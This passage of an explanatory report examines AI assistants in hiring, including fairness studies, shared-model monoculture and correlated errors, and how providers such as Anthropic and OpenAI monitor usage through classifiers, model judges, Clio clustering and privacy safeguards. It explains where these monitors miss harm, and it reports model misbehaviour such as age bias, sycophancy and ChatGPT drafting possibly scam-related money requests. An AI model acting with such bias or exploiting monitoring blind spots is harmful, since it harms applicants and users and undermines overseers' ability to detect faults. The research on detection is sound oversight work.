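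The rule about reliance appears to protect the most important conversations, but it works only if employees recognise that they relied on the answer. Even then, the agency may be allowed to destroy the evidence. Suppose a benefits officer asks an assistant to summarise a long claim, reads the summary and refuses the claim. The summary may well be a federal record, but the guidance also allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the agency puts the summary in that category, it may keep only the refusal letter, which might not mention an assistant.

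Unlike Michigan, which had a file for each finding of fraud, this agency could not tell which of its refusals followed a faulty summary. It could prevent this by requiring staff to save their prompts and the assistant's answers in the case file. In a similar example from the National Archives, an agency requires staff who answer freedom of information requests to save any prompts they used to search its records.

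### Applicants who can't complain and outcomes nobody can match

An applicant who suspects a résumé-scoring tool may find its name on the employer's careers page, but one whose résumé a recruiter pasted into a general assistant sees no such notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects. Detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected, and these applicants don't know they have anything to report.

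Outcome data usually still exists, but nothing connects it to the assistant's answers. The employer has the interview lists and can estimate ages from the résumés, while the provider may have the answers.

The employer's own figures also become harder to interpret if nobody knows which applications went through the assistant. If recruiters used the assistant for only half the applications, and it halved older applicants' chances as before, 75 of the 500 older applicants would get an interview, or 15%, compared with 20% of the younger ones. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 75, far more often than the original gap. An analyst with a list of the applications that went through the assistant could examine those separately and would find the full gap again. Even with half as many applicants, luck alone would produce that gap only about one time in 3,000.

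### What would count as a fair answer?

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it applies only when someone or something selects applicants. A recruiter who asks the assistant for the best five applicants is asking for a selection. If another recruiter asks for each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, there is no obvious rule for deciding whether the assistant's descriptions treat older applicants fairly. An analyst could check whether the descriptions leave out relevant jobs more often for one group, but would first have to decide which jobs were relevant.

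*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that better data would not solve this problem. Researchers had mostly developed the main technical definitions of fairness for systems with a specific task. The paper considers whether each definition could work for a large language model (LLM), the kind of general-purpose model behind these assistants.

One definition requires a system to ignore sensitive attributes such as gender. A lender can delete the gender column from its data, but nobody can remove gender from the huge amount of ordinary text a language model learns from. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without her origin, the sentence no longer makes sense. Models can also guess personal characteristics such as age and gender from how people write.

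Other definitions compare how a system performs for different groups, and the result depends on who is in those groups. One requires equal precision, which in hiring means that the people a tool advances are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Consider a tool that advances 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in every group. If half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, 80% of those it advances from each group are qualified, and the tool passes. At another employer, half of the first group but only a fifth of the second are qualified. There, 80% of those it advances from the first group are qualified but only 50% of those from the second, so the same tool fails. The developer of a single-purpose system can at least check it against the population for which a customer has bought it. A general model has no such population, and Anthis and colleagues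 cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on.

Different uses also call for different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to consider a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Removing that information from a model to make it fairer at lending could make it worse at medicine. Products that each pass their own fairness test can also be unfair in combination, for example when a recruiter pastes an assistant's summaries into a separate ranking tool.

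The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that nobody has established how far a real model could satisfy these definitions. Their case against certifying a model as fair in general is convincing, but it doesn't rule out testing an assistant for one specific use, such as ranking nurses' résumés for one hospital, and they recommend such tests. They also want companies to share information about how people use their assistants, because testers need it to choose realistic cases.

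In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently depending on their names. Their test does not require a decision. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they could take the first message of a real conversation and generate one answer as if Melissa had sent it and another as if Anthony had. They used 1.1 million English messages from paying subscribers and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or identifying medical symptoms.

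OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the two answers, without being told which name had received which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. Since a chatbot's answers vary at random, some pairs will look biased by chance. Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and the chatbot suggests education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones, so the score in this example is zero.

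In a random sample of conversations, the score for gender was below 0.1% for all six models tested. It was higher for some open-ended tasks. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored above 2% when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or general quality of the answers. They also asked people to rate some of the same pairs. On gender, these ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the findings on race are less reliable.

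These results are reassuring about a narrow question. The study covers only first messages in English and only differences that a name can trigger, so it would miss worse answers to people who write in a different style. It also does not cover age. Eloundou and colleagues say that they can't determine how the differences affected people's lives.

Most importantly for hiring, they studied fairness to the user but not "third-person" fairness, their term for fairness to the people a user asks about. They reason that individuals may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and that OpenAI's policies prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people. Both points are fair, but one screening conversation can affect forty applicants, so a count of conversations understates how many people are at risk. A recruiter who reads a summary and then decides for herself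 may also not consider the decision automated.

In the résumé example, changing the recruiter's name would not reveal the age gap. A provider could change the dates on the résumés instead, but it would first have to find the screening conversations. The two papers are compatible. Eloundou and colleagues showed that a provider can measure one kind of bias across dozens of uses, which is useful but falls well short of the general guarantee that Anthis and colleagues consider impossible.

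### Who is responsible for the missing interviews?

With a résumé-scoring tool, an applicant could complain to the employer, who could raise the complaint with the vendor. When recruiters use a general assistant, three parties share control over the outcome, and each has only part of the evidence.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and its terms of use | Conversations, within privacy limits | Who got an interview |
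| Deployer (the employer) | Whether and how staff may use the assistant | Applications and final decisions | Prompts that staff enter in personal accounts |
| User (the recruiter) | The request, and what to do with the answer | Her own conversations and decisions | The pattern across all 2,000 applicants |

Each of them can plausibly blame another. The provider prohibited high-stakes automated decisions, the employer never told anyone to screen résumés this way, and the recruiter used a tool that was already on her computer and made her own decisions. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, call this "finger-pointing" and attribute it to a lack of agreement about who should record what happens after a model's release. They found that model providers collect some information about their models' effects but generally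 don't share it. Companies that build applications on the models may be unable to share their data because of privacy rules or competition.

Many uses of an assistant have no deployer. A patient at home who asks ChatGPT about her blood test is both the user and the affected party, and no hospital or employer is there to check the answer or receive a complaint. Unless she tells her doctor, only she and the AI provider could know about an error.

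### Regulating uses or regulating developers

Lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate what people do with AI or the companies that develop the models. The dispute intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut the models down. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, opposed it because he thought lawmakers should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Anthis and colleagues describe a related objection, that developers can't guarantee the safety of a model that other people will modify and use in unexpected ways. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because its requirements didn't depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings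 or for critical decisions.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill because they thought the most powerful models could cause severe harm if companies developed them without enough care. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued instead that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to individual models or uses. The EU's AI Act combines the approaches by also placing separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

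For ordinary harms like the missing interviews, regulating uses has a clear advantage. Employment discrimination law applies to an employer's selections whether the recruiters used a scoring tool, an assistant or neither. Regulating uses works less well when the duties begin only once someone declares a use, as with the EU's high-risk rules and the American inventories, because undeclared uses don't trigger them.

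Rules for developers apply to the only party that might see the same problem in conversations from many employers, but the laws passed so far focus on other risks. Sidhu and colleagues describe the incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 as involving catastrophic risks, loss of control over a model and similar dangers, so fifty missed interviews would not qualify. An employer that discovered the gap could tell its recruiters to stop using the assistant, but it couldn't know whether the same model was marking down the same applicants at other companies.

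## What changes when many institutions rely on the same model?

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their screening tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use a model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated. The table shows what would happen if 100,000 qualified people each applied to all five employers.

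| | Unrelated errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each employer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants with no wrong rejections | about 59,000 | 90,000 |
| Applicants with five wrong rejections | 1 | 10,000 |

Even a thorough audit of one employer will find a 10% error rate in both cases. An auditor can see the difference only by following the same applicants across employers.

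Usually only the applicant can connect rejections from different firms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. If five recruiters pasted an applicant's résumé into the same assistant, she would get the same run of rejections, but she would have no product name to connect them.

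### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and show that this can harm employers as well as applicants. In their mathematical model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

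If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas using its own evaluator would give it a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which can either appoint the top two candidates from one ranking or appoint one and meet again the next day to rank the rest afresh. Under the conditions they set out, meeting again leads to a better second appointment on average.

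They proved that, under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but leaves the two firms with worse hires in total when both use it than if both had used their own evaluators. Each firm would still do better to use this algorithm, whatever the other firm does. This doesn't apply to every algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would find the two best candidates. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

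The effect on applicants is also disputed. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that employers will still fill their vacancies. In their model, the same number of people find jobs whether or not employers share an algorithm, but different people miss out. With separate algorithms, applicants above a certain quality almost certainly find a job, because one employer's mistake doesn't affect the next employer's decision. With a shared algorithm, some of these applicants find no job, while the applicants it favours have more offers to choose from.

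That argument applies to jobs because their number is limited, but not to medical advice, where a wrong answer to one patient doesn't improve anyone else's answer.

### Measuring who gets rejected everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the five-employer example with fully shared errors, the result is 0.1 / 0.00001, or 10,000.

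They tested whether shared training data increases this overlap, using German credit records and US census data. Some groups of models were trained on the same records, and others on different records from the same source. The two kinds of group had nearly identical error rates, but the models that shared records generally failed more of the same people. In the census data, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compares only group averages could miss much of it.

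Sharing a general model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, models adapted from a shared general model failed fewer of the same people than models trained only on the photographs. The method of adaptation also made a difference. The results show that a shared model doesn't always produce shared failures, but they can't show how much overlap to expect now, because the models tested were much smaller than those behind today's assistants.

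The best evidence from real job applications concerns a single-purpose system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. The data covers 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, and each applicant has the same identifier at every employer. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got none.

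The researchers also simulated what would happen if applicants applied more widely. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of getting no recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Even the least successful of the 939 applicants in their sample would have got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models.

For comparison, they looked at an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those rejections matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the shared vendor made a difference. The experimenters made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and several competent employers might all reject the weakest. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for 330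 days, so one poor performance could count against someone many times.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Choosing different models may not be enough for employers to avoid this problem, because models from different providers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

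Later measurements also suggest that switching providers offers limited protection. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models to judge which of two answers was better. The correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

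This matters for detection because people increasingly use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems will both be wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a patient and a pharmacist each ask a model about a dose, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. Both models will be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 4.6% if the correlation is 0.4, and 10% if the errors are identical. In that last case, the pharmacist would never catch the patient's mistake by asking the model.

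Asking more models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because only 17 problems defeated every model, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

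*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is the study most relevant to the missing interviews. It asked ten models from ten organisations to choose between two job candidates, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. It tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. It counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate.

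Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about who was better qualified, which is what an employer would want. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. If employers used models like these, choosing different providers would therefore do little to protect older applicants.

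In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a serious objection to some of these measurements: unrelated models will often fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity, because if all the models in a comparison share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. Models can also appear to share errors because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and attributed this to flaws in the test.

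An applicant with an unusual career might be rejected everywhere because the models share a bias or because her résumé is hard to assess. The cause makes little difference to her, but it matters more to someone looking for a remedy, since changing models will help only if another model would assess her correctly.

### When a shared model produces different outcomes

Five employers that use the same model may still reject different people. They have different vacancies, their recruiters ask different questions, and some may give the model data on what made their previous employees successful. Pymetrics, for example, generally trained its models on the game results of a client's current employees in the same role. Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews,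 compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But all the firms had the same job description, and Bone and colleagues gave every model the same form of question. Both studies may therefore overstate how much real employers' decisions overlap.

Human review can also make employers' decisions less alike. Suppose the shared model wrongly marks down 10% of qualified applicants, but recruiters at each of five employers independently correct half of these mistakes. Each employer then wrongly rejects 5%, and the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant falls from one in ten to one in 320. That is still far higher than with five unrelated tools, which at a 5% error rate would all reject the same applicant only once in 3.2 million cases. The review also has to include the applicants the model marked down, and one recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed saw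 no need to double-check them.

### One repair for every customer

A shared error is easier to repair than many separate ones. If five employers use five unrelated tools, someone has to find five faults and persuade five vendors to correct them. If they all use one provider's model, the provider can correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025. This works less well for models that customers download and run themselves, because each customer has to install the new version.

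A provider could also detect patterns that are too small for any one customer to see. Suppose an employer interviews 18% of its 500 older applicants and 20% of its 1,500 younger ones. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three, so the employer has no reason to suspect the model. If the provider could combine the figures from ten such employers, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 500. With a hundred employers, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

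These are interview figures, and the provider of a general assistant usually has only conversations. The provider could test the model on résumés with altered dates and might find a bias worth correcting. But to know whether anyone lost an interview because of it, the provider would need to know what the recruiters did next. It would also need some evidence of which applicants were qualified, because a difference in interview rates doesn't by itself show that the model made mistakes. Even pymetrics, whose product was only for hiring, gave the researchers its recommendations but not the employers' final decisions.

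The provider would also need to know which employer and position each conversation concerned, because it could easily miss a disparity in particular positions if it combined data from thousands of employers. Across all pymetrics positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the rule's threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants were for those positions.

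To find people whom every employer rejects, the provider would have to recognise the same applicant in different customers' conversations. Pymetrics could do this because it gave each applicant an identifier. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues warn that privacy rules may make it difficult or impossible to link applicants in this way.

Even a provider with all this information could correct only its own model. If models from five providers share the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found, those applicants could face the same rejections everywhere until each provider corrected its own model.

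## How do providers search usage data for harm?

A provider can fix a fault in its model for every customer at once, but first it has to find it. Its main evidence is usage telemetry, the data it records about how people use the model, including conversations, automatic flags and user ratings. People send far more messages than any team could read, so providers use AI models to do most of the reading.

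A provider can measure a harm that someone has already defined, such as a chatbot telling a lonely user that she doesn't need friends. It can also search for harms that nobody has defined. Finding the fifty missing interviews would probably require this open-ended search, because no one at the provider has a reason to look for them.

### Measuring a harm that someone has defined

Providers usually use a classifier, a model that labels a message or conversation, for example as showing signs of suicidal intent. Anthropic runs several on live conversations, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. A classifier is itself a single-purpose system with a defined task, so its developers can test it much as Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model. They usually report its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall, the share of real cases it flags.

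A provider can also use a model judge, a general-purpose model prompted with a written definition to classify whether a piece of text fits it. OpenAI has used a judge based on GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour and safety problems. A judge needs no special training, but running a large model on every reply is expensive.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft team (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods to monitor psychological harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They scored only the model's replies, which a provider can see and change, instead of trying to detect the harm itself. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one person and bad for another, and the damage may build up over many conversations. Telemetry doesn't show how the user's life is going. Scoring only the replies also reduced the need to label sensitive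 things that users had written.

They defined eight risky behaviours. In four of them, the model claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. The other four are encouraging the user to stay by saying it needs her, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to always agree with her, and helping her invade someone else's privacy.

To train the classifiers, the researchers used AI to generate prompts that might provoke each behaviour, collected 47,062 replies from several models, and had a judge check every reply for all eight behaviours. One person then labelled 2,959 of these reply–behaviour pairs and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of them.

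The resulting system checks each reply in two stages. Software turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each behaviour, a simple statistical model multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. If the probability is above a fairly low threshold, the reply goes to the judge, and the system flags it only if the judge confirms the behaviour. The researchers chose thresholds that send at least 90% of the real cases in their development data to the judge.

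The table compares the cascade with simpler methods on replies that the human annotator labelled. Precision and recall are averages across the eight behaviours.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reduction in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Small neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

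The cascade missed about a quarter of the real cases, but it had the best precision and needed far fewer judge calls than using the judge alone. The reduction is larger when the behaviours are rare. The researchers also tested it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people given free access to OpenAI's models. Checking 10,066 replies for eight behaviours, with three judge calls per check, would take about 242,000 calls. The cascade reduced this by 97.1%, to roughly 7,000.

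That result measures cost, not accuracy, because nobody had labelled the WildChat replies for these behaviours. The cascade also flagged 1.5% of the replies while the judge alone flagged only 0.4%, which is puzzling because the cascade is supposed to flag a reply only when the judge agrees. On other data, precision was about 97% for a small set of replies from conversations involving delusions, but about 76% for excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika, where role-play made the labels harder to apply.

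A single flag means little, so Akpinar and colleagues also looked for repetition in 705 conversations from the research on delusions. After a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same behaviour. This suggests that a provider could look for runs of flags within a conversation. The result doesn't show that the behaviour gets worse over time, since some conversations may contain more of it throughout. The researchers also didn't test whether users with more flags fared worse.

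None of the eight definitions would catch the missing interviews. A provider could add a definition for summaries that leave out an older applicant's relevant experience, but someone would first have to think of that problem.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its five main steps in *Clio*. Suppose one conversation comes from a recruiter who pasted in forty résumés.

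1. **Extract attributes.** A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it. Asked what the user wanted, it might write: "The user asked the assistant to rank applicants for a nursing job." Ordinary software can work out other attributes, such as the number of messages.
2. **Create embeddings.** Software turns each of these short summaries into a list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they can be treated as points that lie close together.
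3. **Form clusters.** An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. **Describe the clusters.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, such as "Screen and rank job applicants".
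5. **Build a hierarchy.** Clio combines the clusters into broader ones, so an analyst can start with business tasks, move down to recruitment and then find applicant screening.

In the third step, k-means tries to make this total as small as possible:

Σⱼ Σₓ∈Cⱼ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here x is a point, Cⱼ is a cluster and μⱼ is the average of its points. The formula favors tight clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that each cluster corresponds to one activity. One recruiter's request for a ranking and another's request for a summary may end up in different clusters, even if both have the same effect on applicants.

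Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each, at 2024 prices. Reading the conversations in the first step accounted for $45 of that. At these prices, cost gives providers little reason not to search their usage data for harm.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, which is the more relevant result for a safety team. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive about such subjects, which probably also made the artificial chats worse.

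### What the clusters revealed

Some abuse becomes visible only when a provider looks across many accounts. Clio found a large cluster in which different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt structure. In a third case, unusual traffic led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases after staff had investigated. It didn't ban anyone automatically for appearing in a cluster.

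Anthropic later developed a related method for monitoring Claude when it operates a computer. The method summarises individual interactions and then looks for patterns across the summaries. A classifier that examines one interaction at a time would struggle to tell whether a request to click a button on a website is part of ordinary software testing or one of thousands of clicks meant to defraud advertisers.

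Clio also helped Anthropic check its safety classifiers. Claude scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed. The researchers then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures usually matched (with a correlation of 0.71), and the researchers examined the clusters where they didn't.

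When Claude rated a cluster of conversations as concerning but the classifiers flagged few of them, the classifiers had probably missed harmful content. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers' flags were probably mistaken in clusters where they flagged many conversations but Claude found little cause for concern. These clusters included statistics for monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons and programming questions related to security.

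The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. So a provider's systems may flag a résumé for a reason unrelated to whether its model treats older applicants fairly.

This comparison can reveal only disagreements. The researchers treated Claude's scores as the truth, with some justification, since the scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. But if Claude and the classifiers overlook the same harm, the cluster looks safe on both measures. The research on correlated errors suggests that using one model to check another doesn't rule this out.

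### What clustering misses

Clustering is a poor way to find rare events. A single conversation about planning a serious attack may end up in a large group about chemistry, or in a group too small to appear in the results. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't establish what a user intends or what happens after the conversation. Someone who asks how a lock works may be a locksmith or a burglar. A search that finds no harm therefore doesn't prove there was none.

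In the recruiters' case, Anthropic could probably use Clio to find that people were using Claude to screen applicants. That would provide part of the missing exposure figure. It would not reveal the age gap, but Anthropic could use typical requests from the cluster to test Claude on résumés with altered dates. A provider can therefore use clustering to decide which tests are worth running, at least for the types of account it includes. Clio's published results left out business customers.

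OpenAI has tried starting with users' reactions instead. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes judges that look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and then group the problems they find. In one case, a user wanted a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained.

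Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful but weak clue. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of the conversations with worsening mood would, and the judges would still have to rule out 24 of every 25.

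The method also depends on the user being unhappy, so it can miss harm to other people. ChatGPT helped one user write increasingly intense requests for money to another person, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges noticed only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They would see no distress from a recruiter who is pleased with her list of five applicants.

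### Which tools providers use in 2026

Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but received only group descriptions and totals.

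The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Such figures depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, and a badly worded question is hard to spot because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford group because it suspected that a faulty prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

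Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Claude also tends to exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The 2024 accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not Claude's judgements about its own behaviour or users' emotions.

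Anthropic recommends using a classifier to sort conversations into fixed categories when estimating how common something is, and then using clusters to understand what each category contains. The two methods work best together because providers can also use clusters to find harms worth defining, then count them with a classifier.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads on deliberate misuse: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. Investigators review the suspicious activity and ban the accounts involved. When Insights detects violations of the company's rules, Anthropic passes the grouped results to its safety staff.

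Google and Microsoft have similar tools, though their published studies mostly describe how people use AI. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes OCTO, a clustering tool that organises the conversations used in ATLAS, Google's study of AI use around the world. Microsoft's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) ran classifiers on Bing Copilot conversations after automatic filters had removed details such as phone numbers. It analysed only the classifiers' outputs and reported figures for groups of more than 200 users. These studies show that both companies can analyse conversations on a large scale, but not how thoroughly they search them for harm.

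### Protecting the people in the data

Users tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so searching their conversations for harm can expose private information. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers of protection apply. The model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out private information. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters is also instructed to omit private details, and a final model removes any description that still contains them.

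Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect using 5,000 conversations. An automated check found private information in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final cluster descriptions.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it omits the minimum cluster size and the final audit. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, which they can trace to individual accounts. Otherwise, Clio would discard a cluster that came from one abusive user, and investigators could not ban a spam network they found. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour, but this applies to the research uses, not to safety investigations.

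Even grouped results can leak private information if their descriptions are carelessly written. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 artificial conversations, many containing invented email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiable text. Any of these "canaries" that appeared in a cluster's published description counted as a leak. When the descriptions quoted examples from the conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries leaked at least one.

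Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to remove text that looked like personal details. The leaks stopped, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32. Some of the lost clusters could have been the unusual ones that a safety team would most want to see.

The experiment is a good argument against quoting users, but it doesn't show that Clio leaks at a similar rate. Mehta didn't test Clio, which instructs its model to leave out private details. The protections' complete success is also limited evidence of how well they work, because the removal software had patterns designed to match the canaries. It could easily miss a description such as "the only dentist in the village".

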